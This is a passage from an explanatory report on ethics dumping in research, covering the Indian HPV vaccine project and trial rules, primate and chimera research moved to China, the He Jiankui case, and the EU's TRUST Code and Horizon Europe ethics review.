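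By March 2010, when the authorities suspended the project, 24,777 girls aged 10 to 14 had received at least one dose. Seven of them died before the suspension or soon after it, five in Andhra Pradesh and two in Gujarat. The *Final Report of the Committee appointed by the Govt. of India* (2011) concluded that the deaths were "most probably unrelated to the vaccine". Autopsies showed that two girls had swallowed pesticide. A third drowned in a well, and the committee attributed a fourth death to malaria. It was less sure about the other three deaths, for which doctors had suggested a snake bite, a viral fever and a sudden brain illness. The deaths followed no common pattern, and the overall death rate in the area had not risen significantly.

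The committee's conclusion is very likely right, but the project could add little evidence about safety. It relied on the routine system for reporting side effects, which barely worked. Pain at the injection site is the most common reaction to almost any vaccine, yet staff in Andhra Pradesh recorded it in only ten of 14,091 girls after the first dose, and staff in Gujarat recorded no cases. One girl died in August 2009, and the ethics committee did not hear of it until the end of January. PATH (2013) pointed to better evidence from outside the project, where more than 100 million doses had been given worldwide without a death that anyone had traced to the vaccine.

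The handling of consent forms was a more serious failing. In Andhra Pradesh, hostel wardens and head teachers signed 2,763 of the 14,254 forms, almost one in five, in place of the girls' parents. A local welfare official had authorised this in a circular that the protocol did not mention. Wardens may reasonably sign for emergency treatment when parents are far away, but this study could have waited while staff wrote to the parents, because the vaccine was against a cancer that develops decades later. In Gujarat, the ethics committee insisted that a parent or guardian sign in front of a government employee, and guardians signed only 545 of 10,706 forms. The same foreign-sponsored project thus treated families quite differently depending on how firm the local committee was.

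The inquiry called these "minor deficiencies" and recommended no punishment. *Alleged Irregularities in the Conduct of Studies* (2013), a report by a committee of members of both houses of India's Parliament, was far harsher. It accused PATH of calling a clinical trial an "observational study" to escape the rules, and of serving the manufacturers by trying to get their vaccines into the national programme. It criticised the research council for promising in 2007 to support decisions on a vaccine that India had not yet licensed. It also found that one of the inquiry's three members headed a hospital department where Merck was paying for a trial of the same vaccine.

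PATH replied that it had no financial stake in the vaccines and that the research council itself had classed the project as something other than a trial. That is a fair defence of PATH's intentions, but it also shows how much the project depended on an adviser that was meant to guard ethical standards. The parliamentary committee was right that nobody had thoroughly investigated the deaths, but it had no evidence for its suggestion that the vaccine might cause suicidal thoughts.

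Whether the project was ethics dumping depends on which part one considers. American doctors were already giving the vaccine to girls of this age, and an American ethics committee had approved the study. But it is hard to imagine an American committee knowingly letting hostel wardens and head teachers sign more than 2,700 consent forms in place of parents in a study in the United States.

### The Supreme Court and the 2013 rules

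In February 2012 Swasthya Adhikar Manch, a health rights group from the city of Indore, asked the Supreme Court to act against trials that had enrolled patients without proper consent or failed to compensate them for injuries. The government told the court that more than 2,600 people had died during trials of 475 new drugs between 2005 and 2012, according to Down To Earth's *Checks on drug trials*. Newspapers widely repeated the number, but it is a poor measure of the trials' danger because it includes patients who died of the cancer or heart disease that had brought them to the hospital. A parliamentary report said the drug regulator was short of staff and accused it of colluding with companies.

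The health ministry began changing the rules on 30 January 2013. Sponsors now had to compensate participants for injury or death, and the definition of injury was very broad. *Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns* explains that sponsors could owe money if the experimental drug failed to work, or if a patient received a placebo. If a company gave a new drug to 200 people with advanced lung cancer and it did nothing, the company could face 200 claims, even though finding out whether the drug worked was the purpose of the trial. Other changes that year required ethics committees to register with the government and limited how many trials one doctor could run.

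In September the Supreme Court halted trials of new drugs until the government had a system for monitoring them. In October it ordered researchers to record the consent conversation on video. Such a recording would have settled what the nurses in Kano told the parents. But being recorded can make patients uneasy, especially those with a disease they want to keep secret. *A Retrospective Study of Ethics Committee Monitoring Checklists* reports that the government later limited the requirement to vulnerable participants in trials of new chemical compounds, and required only audio recording for those with HIV or leprosy.

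### What the approval figures show

The government reported its yearly totals in answers to the Lok Sabha (2012), parliament's lower house, and in a later answer to the Parliament of India.

| Year | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 492 | 488 |
| 2010 | 546 | 529 |
| 2011 | 306 | 283 |
| 2012 | 480 | 253 |
| 2013 | 207 | 73 |

The largest drop in approvals came in 2011, before the Supreme Court case and two years before the new rules. The regulator still approved nearly every application, but sponsors submitted 44% fewer. The scandal over the HPV vaccine had broken the year before, and bad publicity is a plausible cause, although this can't be confirmed from the figures.

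Applications recovered to 480 in 2012, so sponsors had not abandoned India, but the regulator approved only about half that number of trials. It granted 244 approvals by the end of October and just nine more in the rest of the year. It had therefore almost stopped approving trials before the compensation rule existed. Applications and approvals did not both collapse until 2013, by which time the rule, the court's orders and the regulator's caution were all affecting trials.

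People in the industry gave a simpler explanation, that strict rules drove the trials away. PharmAsia News' *India Clinical-Trial Approvals Dropped to 23 Last Year From 270 In 2008* (2014) linked the decline to complaints by drug makers. Its count for 2013 is far below the official 73. An interview in The Hindu also linked a 50% drop in trials to the stricter rules, with few companies coming forward. *Across Time*, a history of Indian trials, attributes the fall mainly to sponsors waiting for the government to explain the rules. That explanation fits the figures for 2013 better than those for the two years before.

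### Abroad, delayed or abandoned

Nobody seems to have traced what happened to the missing trials, but some were delayed or stopped. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the US National Institutes of Health suspended 40 Indian trials in July 2013, and the Supreme Court held up 157 that the regulator had already approved.

Indirect evidence suggests that others went abroad. Pharmaceutical Technology found that industry-sponsored trials fell every year from 2010 to 2013, while other trials kept increasing until 2012. One would expect this pattern if sponsors were leaving, because a drug company can recruit patients in another country, while a professor at a hospital in Chennai usually can't. One would also expect it if companies simply cared more about bad publicity. *How Civil Society Organisations Changed the Regulation of Clinical Trials in India* reports that the American research firm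 Quintiles and the drug company AstraZeneca closed units in Hyderabad and Bangalore, but the closures don't show where the companies ran their next trials.

Sponsors that left India in 2013 could not count on quicker approval elsewhere. *The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)* describes a large heart disease trial that had 22 Indian sites recruiting when the rules changed. India had taken three to six months to approve the trial, compared with about nine in Canada and a year in Indonesia. The researchers gave up on Brazil, China and Argentina after two years of trying. Anyone with access to the 2012 applications could largely settle whether sponsors moved their trials by looking up each drug in the international trial registries.

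### The 2019 rules and after

The regulator had already begun to repair the system. *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* (Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, 2016) describes training for ethics committees, clearer guidelines on compensation and faster handling of applications. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare reported 129 approvals in 2016, 213 in 2017 and 196 in 2018.

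In March 2019 India replaced its piecemeal amendments with the New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules. The regulator now has 90 working days to decide on a trial of a drug from abroad. It has 30 for a drug discovered and made in India, and the sponsor may start the trial if the regulator hasn't replied by then. The rules kept compensation but narrowed the clause that had most alarmed companies. A sponsor is now liable for a drug's failure, or for the effects of a placebo, only if the trial withheld standard care that was available. This is a sensible correction, but it doesn't settle the old argument about what counts as "available" in a district without a laboratory.

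India has continued to make research easier to start. In September 2025 the health ministry proposed letting companies make small quantities of many drugs for testing after notifying the regulator, without waiting for a licence. By March 2026 India had also begun a national campaign offering 14-year-old girls free Gardasil, the HPV vaccine used in Khammam, according to ANI's *Measures taken to strengthen HPV vaccination programme following parliamentary committee recommendations*. The price probably explains part of the 16-year wait, since three doses cost about 9,000 rupees in 2010, but the scandal surely contributed too. Newslaundry's *HPV vaccine rollout faces wild theories and real questions* (2026) was still discussing the seven deaths as the campaign began.

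### Raising standards alone

India's rules protected people only in India. A sponsor that disliked the rules could enrol patients in another country under that country's rules, and American law did not require it to offer those patients compensation or a recorded consent interview. American law does not require sponsors to compensate injured participants in the United States either, so a company that left India over the compensation rule was not necessarily avoiding a standard its own country would have imposed.

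The recovery suggests that a host country can keep stronger protections without losing all its trials. Approvals almost tripled between 2013 and 2017, even though committees still had to register, sponsors had to pay for injuries, and researchers had to record consent from vulnerable participants. India probably lost more trials to uncertainty and delay than to the protections themselves. The evidence is mixed, though, because India had also softened its strictest requirements by then, and the 2017 total was still only 40% of the 2010 peak. India may have been better off without some of the trials that never came back, but the totals don't show how many. China's halt in gene and cell therapy trials after Order 818 could ease in a similar way once hospitals learn what the new reviewers will accept.

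## Laboratory research moved to China

A drug trial has to go where there are suitable patients, but scientists can take research on monkeys or embryos to any country with the animals, the equipment and a willing institution. Often nobody living there takes any risk, in which case the usual complaint about ethics dumping, that researchers use poor people for experiments they could not do at home, doesn't apply. The work may still have moved to avoid review at home.

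### A primate laboratory leaves Tübingen

The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis was a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, where his team studied monkeys' brains with implanted electrodes. In 2014 the animal rights group SOKO Tierschutz planted a caretaker who secretly filmed about 100 hours of work in his laboratory over six months. German television broadcast some of the footage, which showed monkeys with metal plugs in their skulls and one monkey vomiting, apparently because electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. About 800 people protested outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*.

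In April 2015 the institute's parent body, the Max Planck Society, announced that Logothetis would finish his current primate experiments and then use only rodents. Research Professional News reported that he cited a lack of support from his institution as one reason. In an open letter, the Max Planck Society (2018) replied that it had advised him not to stop and had paid for his lawyers and security.

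Early in 2018 prosecutors sought a penalty order against Logothetis and two of his staff for mistreating animals. A German court can issue such an order without a trial, but the accused can object and have the case heard, as Logothetis did. The society barred him from supervising or performing animal experiments until the case ended, and said that his department had failed to separate responsibility for the animals' welfare from responsibility for the experiments. The European and American neuroscience societies protested in the *FENS-SfN joint statement on the treatment of Professor Nikos Logothetis* that his employer was treating him as guilty before he could defend himself. A court dismissed the case that December, according to *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020), published by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments.

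In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he was moving to Shanghai to lead the new International Center for Primate Brain Research with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo. Science's *China bets big on brain research with massive cash infusion* (2022) reported that he had moved most of his team by September 2022.

### Why he went

Logothetis left Germany although primate research was still legal there, the Max Planck Society wanted to keep funding it, and another neuroscientist, Stefan Treue, was working with monkeys in Göttingen. By leaving, he escaped the protests. He said the authorities and the public in China accept primate research much more readily than Europeans do. Deborah Cao, an expert on animal law at Griffith University in Australia, told Science that China has no animal rights group focusing on research animals.

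Activists scrutinise laboratories in addition to formal review. The undercover film led to an official investigation, and the society found failings in how the department was organised. A laboratory that moves beyond the reach of activists loses this check on its work, even if the written rules are just as strict. But some of the activists' supporters had threatened to kill a scientist, which gave him good reason to leave regardless of what he thought of the rules.

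China also offered him far more scientifically. The Shanghai institute was building a site for up to 6,000 primates, many of them genetically modified. "Scientifically it's incredible," he said in an interview quoted by Speaking of Research (2020). In 2021 no American or European laboratory kept a line of genetically modified monkeys, according to The Economist. Foreign scientists could not easily import these animals either. China banned the export of wild animals in February 2020, allowing exceptions for research only with government approval, and major airlines had stopped carrying primates as cargo.

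Monkeys were also much cheaper to buy and keep in China. The Transmitter, citing figures in *Nature* from before the export ban, reported that a research monkey cost $6,000 in the United States and $1,000 in China, and that its daily care cost $20 and $5. At those prices, buying 20 monkeys and keeping them for five years would cost about $850,000 in the United States and $200,000 in China.

Other German scientists have moved to China without a dispute over animals. Wolfgang Baumeister, who makes three-dimensional images of large molecules, left a Max Planck institute in Munich for ShanghaiTech University in 2019. Briefly's *Why I moved my research to China from Germany* links his move to mandatory retirement in Germany. Logothetis probably left because of the hostility in Germany and the monkeys in Shanghai. Evidence that he left for weaker formal review is hard to find, since he had given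 up primate work in Germany while it was still legal and funded.

There may be other cases that have received less publicity. The association Animal Research Tomorrow quotes a German specialist who said that the relocation of primate studies is hard to prove and little discussed. It also cites a European researcher who said that many colleagues were building links with China but kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations.

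### Was it ethics dumping?

The animal rights group PETA said it was. In *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, Zachary Toliver accused Logothetis of trying to dodge public scrutiny and argued that such experiments are as unethical in any other country as in Germany. That is a reasonable point about animals, since a monkey can't consent in either place and an electrode in its brain does the same harm in Shanghai as in Tübingen. But it also counts against the experiments in Germany, which German law allowed.

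Speaking of Research replied that the accusation of ethics dumping would hold only if Chinese laboratories worked without ethics approval, which it said was untrue. This reading is too narrow, because the European Commission's definition covers research that Europe would not accept, and a local committee can approve such research. The group had a stronger case in objecting to the assumption that Chinese standards must be lower. Visiting scientists in the mid-2010s were generally pleased with the care in China's primate facilities, and a neuroscientist in Shenzhen told Science in 2022 that the rules on handling animals were getting stricter.

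The TRUST criteria count harm to animals, so the monkeys could be victims of dumping. The move fails the criteria mainly because Germany did not prohibit the research. That could change with the experiment. Poo's team once used 325 gene-edited embryos and 65 surrogate mothers to produce five cloned macaques with disturbed sleep, anxiety and depression. Many European committees would probably have refused this. If a German laboratory designed such a study and ran it in Shanghai for that reason, the label would fit much better. (Japan also breeds genetically modified monkeys for research, so a country's willingness to do so is not by itself a sign of weak review.)

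PETA also asked the *Journal of Neurophysiology* not to publish any research that Logothetis's group did in China. The editor answered that authors anywhere could submit work if they met the journal's ethical standards. This seems right, because a ban on a whole country's work, like the proposed one on Chinese drug trial data, would exclude careful laboratories too.

### Human cells in monkey embryos

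Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, a Spanish biologist at the Salk Institute in California, wanted to grow human organs in pigs for transplants. In 2017 his team found that pig embryos took up very few human cells. He then turned to macaques, which are much more closely related to humans, to learn what helps the cells of two species develop together.

The experiments took place in China with scientists from Kunming University of Science and Technology. The team injected 25 human stem cells, made from a donor's skin cells, into each monkey embryo six days after fertilisation. A day later it found human cells in 132 embryos. Of these, 103 were still developing on day 10, but only three survived to day 19, and none lived beyond day 20. The team published the results in *Cell* in April 2021 as *Chimeric contribution of human extended pluripotent stem cells to monkey embryos*. The American law professor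 Hank Greely wrote in BioNews' *Human-monkey chimeric embryos* that, on average, 3% to 4% of the cells in the embryos that kept developing were human. Nobody put an embryo into a uterus, so none could have become an animal.

Members of the team gave different reasons for working in China. The Spanish newspaper El País revealed the project in July 2019 and reported that the researchers had gone there to avoid legal obstacles. Estrella Núñez, a collaborator at the Catholic University of Murcia in Spain, told the paper that the monkey experiments were in China because, in principle, they "cannot be done here" (quoted by BioEdge). In 2021 Izpisua Belmonte told the news agency EFE that Spain, the United States and Britain all allowed such work with the right authorisation, and that the team had chosen China for strictly scientific reasons (interview in Panamá América, *Científicos españoles cultivan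 embriones de mono con células humanas en China*).

He was at least partly right about the United States. The National Institutes of Health would not fund research on human-monkey embryos, but this did not ban the research. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* points out that private foundations had paid for most of his team's work on pigs while the agency's funding was frozen. The two statements about Spain can both be true if a permit was possible but unlikely.

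The team also had a good scientific reason to work in Kunming. Weizhi Ji's laboratory there had developed the method that keeps macaque embryos alive outside the body for up to 20 days, and Technology Networks' *Human–Monkey Chimeric Embryos* describes how the experiment built on it. Izpisua Belmonte could perhaps have taken the method to California, but he would still have needed monkey eggs and people experienced with the method. Núñez's remark is hard to dismiss, because she made it before the results became controversial and had no obvious reason to invent a legal problem. The team probably chose China for both legal and scientific reasons. It would help to know whether they ever applied for permission in Spain.

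China's 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cells ban human–animal chimera embryos, according to *What counts as an embryo?* (Sawai, Ishida and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines may not have stopped the experiment because the team used reprogrammed skin cells rather than embryonic stem cells. (Laws in Australia and elsewhere have a comparable gap, because they cover animal cells added to human embryos but not human cells added to animal ones.) At a 2021 conference, a Chinese expert, Peng, said that no specific law applied to such work and that ethics boards would not approve growing mixed embryos for an extended period, according to *Manufacturing with pluripotent stem cells (PSConf 2021)*. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment that ran for almost three weeks, unless ethics boards set different limits.

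Greely reports that committees for animal research and for human research approved the study, and Izpisua Belmonte said the team had also consulted bioethicists outside its institutions. Greely thought the goals worthwhile, but he didn't know whether the person who donated the skin cells had agreed to this particular use. He also criticised the team for saying nothing publicly between the leak in 2019 and the paper in 2021.

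The embryos had no brains and could not suffer, so the clearest possible victims are the female monkeys that supplied the eggs. Anyone who calls the project ethics dumping on other grounds has to argue that mixing the two species is wrong in itself. A host country can reasonably reject that moral view, as Britain rejects Germany's view of research on human embryos.

### He Jiankui and his American adviser

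In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third edited baby was born later. He Jiankui worked at a university in Shenzhen, so he had not moved his research abroad. Unlike the monkey embryos, the embryos he edited became children, who have to live with the effects of the editing.

The foreign collaborator was Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser at Rice University in Texas. Science's *The untold story of the circle of trust* (2019) reported that Deem watched one of the meetings at which couples gave consent, though his lawyers say he never met the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos were edited. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In 'CRISPR Babies' Project* (2019) reported that the paper submitted to *Nature* named him as senior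 author. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* notes that STAT later reported that he regularly received data from the trial, which he denies. Rice said that it had known nothing about the work and that the work broke scientific guidelines wherever it took place. The university held an ethics investigation, and Deem has since left.

Such an experiment was banned in the United States. If Deem took part as a researcher, the experiment fits the TRUST criteria better than either of the monkey projects. A scientist from a rich country would have joined research that his own country prohibited and that took place in a middle-income one. The research also exposed children to a risk with no good medical reason, since there are ordinary ways to avoid HIV.

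But China's rules did not allow the experiment either. The 2003 guidelines banned putting research embryos into a uterus. He Jiankui forged ethics review documents and deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos, according to the court findings in South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case*. He would have had no reason to forge the documents if approval had not been required. The forgery resembles the backdated letter from Kano, but He produced his documents in time to start the experiment. Enforcement failed because nobody checked the approval with the people who had supposedly given it.

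In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues, none of whom was a qualified doctor, of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison, one colleague to two years, and the other to a suspended sentence of 18 months (Reuters, *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*).

### How quickly China changed its rules

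China took 13 months to punish He Jiankui and much longer to reform the oversight system he had deceived. Its first Civil Code, adopted in 2020, includes an article on research involving human genes and embryos, and implanting gene-edited human embryos became a criminal offence in 2021. In February 2023, new measures extended ethics review to research on human cells, tissues and embryos. BioEdge notes that the measures cover research institutions and allow sanctions for misconduct such as fabrication.

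A broader set of rules, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, took effect that December. They require ethics review for research that uses laboratory animals, and a second review by outside experts for seven especially sensitive kinds of work. These include some AI systems, for which the government issued separate review measures in April 2026. They also include putting human stem cells into animal embryos and letting the embryos develop into animals in a uterus, according to China Justice Observer. Repeating Izpisua Belmonte's experiment in a dish today would apparently need only the ordinary review, but an attempt to bring such an embryo to birth would need both.

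In April 2025 the science ministry added guidelines on human organoids, which are small tissues grown from stem cells, and on embryo models made from stem cells. The guidelines forbid implanting the embryo models in a uterus. Sawai and colleagues report that the guidelines are binding in practice despite their name.

Order 818, which covers treatments tested on patients, did not take effect until May 2026, more than seven years after the twins' birth became public. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reported that, less than two weeks before the order took effect, the health ministry had published draft rules to close loopholes that let some institutions profit from experimental treatments. Both measures came after the death of the six-year-old girl who died following gene editing in Shanghai in March 2025.

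A scientist therefore cannot rely on another country's lenient rules lasting, though the risk depends on how long the work takes. Logothetis needed about two years to move most of his team. A primate centre must operate for decades to justify its cost, so it would be a poor investment if its main attraction were a gap in the law. The monkey embryos lived for less than three weeks, so a visiting team could finish a similar experiment long before any government closed the gap.

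## The European Union's campaign against ethics dumping

Research funders can set conditions before work starts, wherever it takes place, and the European Union does this with its grants. It refuses to fund research in countries such as Zambia or Vietnam that all 27 EU member states prohibit, and applicants must confirm that at least one member state would allow what they plan to do abroad.

### From a call for proposals to a code

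When the European Commission took up the problem in 2013, it wanted ethics committees, funders, governments and groups representing local people to work together, starting from real cases in the countries where the research happens.

The TRUST project ran from 2015 to 2018 under Doris Schroeder, a moral philosopher at the University of Central Lancashire in England. It cost €2.65 million, of which the EU paid €2.14 million, according to the European Commission's *A global code of conduct to counter ethics dumping*. The team offered prizes of up to €2,000 in its competition for cases, and consulted more than 30 members and chairs of ethics committees in poorer countries. Schroeder and colleagues sorted what they learned into 88 risks. The team waited until then to check which of these risks existing guidelines already covered, because it thought the field had been shaped too much by American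 medical research.

Two people from Britain and two from South Africa wrote the first draft. The final version, finished in May 2018, has 23 short articles and 56 named authors. The liveliest argument was over research that rich countries prohibit. Some of the project's partners wanted to rule it out altogether in poorer countries, while others wanted to allow exceptions. In the end they allowed exceptions only if researchers justify them in public.

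At the request of outside commenters, the team also softened the draft by adding "wherever possible" to the articles on involving local communities, on including local researchers and on seeking local ethics review. The qualifier makes these articles more realistic, but it also gives hurried researchers an excuse to skip the steps. It probably does the least damage in the article on ethics review, which also treats approval by a host-country committee as vital wherever such a committee exists.

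### The San and the sex workers of Nairobi

Two groups that researchers often study helped to write the Code. One was the San, traditionally hunter-gatherers, who number about 100,000 and live mainly in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. Geneticists are interested in them because they may descend from some of the earliest modern humans. In 2010 *Nature* published the genomes of four San men from Namibia. Each man had agreed verbally, and the Namibian government and university ethics committees in three countries had approved the study, according to The Scientist's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*.

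San leaders objected that the researchers had bypassed them, and they found some of the published conclusions insulting. When they asked how the men had given consent, the researchers declined to provide details, saying that ethics committees had approved the project. In the Kano and St Kitts cases, by contrast, no committee had approved anything. The problem here was that nobody had asked the men's relatives and community, even though a person's genome also reveals things about them.

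In March 2017 the South African San published their own code of research ethics, with legal and editorial help from the TRUST team. Leaders of three groups, representing about 8,000 people, drew it up, according to Scientific American. It contains the same four values as the TRUST Code and adds a fifth, proper process, which requires researchers to go through the San Council before they approach anyone. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who died in 2016, compared this to entering a house by the door instead of the window. The San can refuse to work again with an institution whose researchers break the code, and have said they might publish offenders' names.

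These penalties matter because the San code is not a law, but their reach is limited. The council represents the San of South Africa, so the code would not have covered the four men in Namibia whose genomes prompted it.

Down To Earth's *The San people of southern Africa* includes a more basic criticism, that ethics codes for research on the San can oppress vulnerable groups, leave the benefits vague and be hard to follow. Oppression could happen where leaders must approve a study first. A woman who wants to take part in research on domestic violence, for instance, might need permission from the men whose behaviour she would describe. Under Article 9 of the TRUST Code, a community's agreement can't replace an individual's consent, but this doesn't help someone who wants to join a study that her leaders have refused.

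In Nairobi, the project worked with an organisation that runs clinics for about 33,000 sex workers, who can also volunteer for medical studies. Sex work is illegal in Kenya, so the project did not publish which suggestion came from whom. Article 15 of the Code requires researchers to agree on special safety measures with local partners if taking part in a study could expose people to prosecution, and it gives sex work as an example. A former sex worker from Nairobi later presented her community's demands to the European Parliament.

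### Four values and the articles that matter most

The Code rests on four values: fairness, respect, care and honesty. Schroeder and colleagues preferred values to detailed rules because partners in different countries can then work out the specifics together. They use fairness mostly to mean a fair exchange, in which people who bear the burdens of a study get something back, such as research on a disease they have. Respect means accepting a decision one disagrees with, unless it seriously violates human rights. Care means putting participants' welfare ahead of the results, and it extends to animals and the environment. Honesty covers what researchers leave out as well as what they tell people, so a consent form full of untranslated English terms is dishonest even if every word is true.

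Nearly everyone can agree to values this broad, so any constraint on researchers has to come from the articles. Article 1 requires research to be relevant to the place where it happens, and researchers must decide this with local partners. It would rule out testing a treatment for a disease that local people don't get. It is less useful against a trial of an expensive blood pressure tablet, because high blood pressure is common almost everywhere. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a trial is worth the burden only if the community will be able to get the product, but none of the 23 articles expressly requires a sponsor to supply a successful drug afterwards. The lack of such a commitment was one of the main weaknesses of the HIV trials in the 1990s.

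Article 10 requires approval from an ethics committee in the host country even if a committee at home has already approved the study. This addresses a complaint from Kenyan committee chairs that foreign researchers thought local approval unnecessary. Article 11 adds that researchers should treat these committees with respect, including by using the committees' own application forms, but neither article provides more staff for overworked committees.

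Article 14 comes closest to a ban on ethics dumping. Under it, researchers should not run studies in a poorer country that a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict. They may make an exception for local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries don't have, if local people agree and the researchers publish their reasons. The rule handles the Swedish malaria vaccine trial well. It doesn't settle the argument over placebos in Bangkok, because it doesn't specify whether poverty counts as such a condition. But a sponsor that followed it would at least have had to publish its reasons for using a placebo.

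The Code is stricter about animals than about people. If the host country protects animals less well than the researcher's home country, Article 17 requires the higher standard, with no exceptions. The difference makes sense because a local disease can change which risks are worth taking for a child, but a monkey's suffering doesn't depend on where the experiment takes place.

### The permissible-at-home test

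The TRUST Code is not law either. The binding rules are in the regulation behind Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027 (European Union, 2025). Article 18 bars funding for research that every member state prohibits, whether it takes place inside or outside the EU. Article 19 requires applicants to confirm that any activities outside the EU "would have been allowed in a Member State" and to follow a European code on research integrity, but it doesn't mention the TRUST Code. The Commission adopted the TRUST Code in August 2018 as a "mandatory reference document", which in practice seems to mean that applicants and reviewers should consult it.

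The host country's permission is necessary but not sufficient, since the research must also be allowed in at least one EU country. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) suggests that researchers prove this with an opinion from an ethics body there. This is sensible because much of what European committees refuse is not prohibited by any statute.

A trial passes the EU's test, however, as long as one of the 27 member states would allow it. Suppose 26 states required six months of animal tests before healthy volunteers could take a new painkiller, and one required only three. A German team could then use EU money to run the trial in Kenya after three months of tests, even though Germany would forbid the same trial in Berlin. This could still be ethics dumping under the TRUST criteria, which depend on what the researcher's own country allows.

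The test also applies to the protocol rather than to what happens in the clinic. If staff backdate consent forms, the protocol may still be legal in every member state, and only a visit or a complaint would reveal the backdating.

The regulation also doesn't make clear what counts as the same activity when medical care differs, so reviewers have to decide. This revives the old dispute over the standard of care.

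### From self-assessment to sanctions

Every applicant begins with a self-assessment. A table lists categories such as research on people, research on animals, personal data, artificial intelligence and work outside the EU, and anyone who ticks a box must explain the issue and how they will deal with it. If the project involves a poorer country, they must also describe how it responds to local needs and what local people will gain. The explanation has two parts of up to 5,000 characters each, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), although applicants can add an annex.

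Screening takes place during or shortly after the scientific evaluation. Two ethics experts read each shortlisted proposal in full. The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022) lists two exceptions, proposals that raise no ethics issues and proposals that involve human embryos or embryonic stem cells. The latter go directly to a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a proposal, clear it on conditions such as appointing an independent ethics adviser, or refer it for the fuller assessment.

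The ethics assessment covers serious or complex issues and takes place before the Commission signs the grant. The University of Ljubljana lists experiments on monkeys and studies of children from developing countries as examples of such issues. The experts ask for further documents and can write specific requirements into the grant agreement. If they still can't clear the proposal after a second assessment, the EU will not fund it.

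Researchers must then get each approval before they start the work that needs it. They must also follow whatever the ethics panels require later, as Karatzas (2022) explains in slides on the grant agreement. During the project the Commission can have its own staff check compliance or bring in outside experts for a more detailed review. In severe cases it can order an audit and then change the grant, reduce it or end the project, according to BBMRI-ERIC's *Ethics Appraisal Process*, a guide from a European network of biobanks.

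### One proposal, start to finish

In a hypothetical proposal, a university in Lisbon, with partners in Italy, Sweden and Zambia, asks for €3 million to test a new antibiotic syrup on 600 Zambian children with pneumonia. Rural clinics there often run out of the usual antibiotic, so the researchers plan to give half the children a placebo.

The lead scientist ticks the boxes for research on people, personal data and non-EU countries. She writes that Zambian law permits the trial and confirms that Portugal would allow it too, reasoning that Portugal allows placebo trials of new drugs. The two experts who screen the proposal refer it for assessment because it involves children in a developing country.

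The assessors ask for an opinion from a European ethics committee. A committee in Lisbon replies that it would never let doctors withhold an effective antibiotic from a child with pneumonia, wherever the child lived. The university redesigns the trial so that the control group gets the usual antibiotic, which the project will buy. The trial now needs 1,500 children, and the extra cost uses up the money set aside for laboratory equipment in Lisbon.

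The assessors clear the new version on two conditions. A Zambian committee must approve it before any child joins, and parents must receive a consent form in Bemba, a local language. The Zambian committee then adds a condition that nobody in Europe had thought of, which is that the project may not hire nurses away from the district's clinics. (Article 16 of the TRUST Code covers this problem, but it takes someone who knows the district to notice it.)

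In the second year, a check reveals that one clinic enrolled 40 children before the Zambian approval arrived. The Commission can reduce the grant or end it, but the children have already taken part. Ending the project could also interrupt treatment for properly enrolled children. For a breach like this, a smaller grant and closer supervision would probably be better than termination.

The request for an outside opinion was the most important step in this example, because if the assessors had accepted the scientist's own confirmation, the placebo trial might have gone ahead with EU money. The Commission's guidance lists such an opinion among the documents an applicant provides on request.

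### Who has adopted the Code, and whether it works

By December 2025 the Code's website listed 23 main adopters (TRUST, 2018). They include a partnership that funds clinical trials in Africa, research funders in the Netherlands, Poland and Estonia, the University of Cape Town, the Association of Commonwealth Universities and the journal publisher Nature Portfolio. At least six of the 23 had staff who helped write the Code, so their support is weak evidence that it persuaded anyone else. No drug company is on the list, although Sanofi, Roche, Novartis, GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim all advised on the text.

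In *Why values*, Andanda gives the most useful account of what has happened since. She is a law professor in Johannesburg who reviews the ethics of proposals for the European Research Council, the EU body that funds basic research. She finds the uptake of the four values impressive. Many applicants who plan to work with marginalised groups now discuss with those groups what a fair share of the benefits would be.

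She also sees the same weaknesses repeatedly. Applicants promise to report their findings to a community but budget nothing for translation into the local language. They treat co-authorship and training for local scientists as benefit-sharing and overlook the people they are studying. Some cite the EU's data protection law without considering the host country's. Others want to draw on a community's cultural heritage but include no plan to protect it from misuse.

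This is evidence that reviewers use the Code to find real problems, but only weak evidence that the Code has changed how researchers behave. Andanda helped write the Code and gives no figures, and a proposal contains only what applicants promise to do. Researchers who know that reviewers look for the four values have a good reason to mention them, whether or not they intend to follow them.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the Code or the EU's review has reduced ethics dumping. The Commission could probably do much of this research from its own files, by counting how many proposals failed the permissible-at-home test and how many changed their design after an assessment, and by reviewing what later checks found abroad. If almost no proposals failed, the rule could be deterring bad projects, or reviewers could be accepting applicants' word. The findings from the later checks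 would help show which explanation is right.

### Research without EU money

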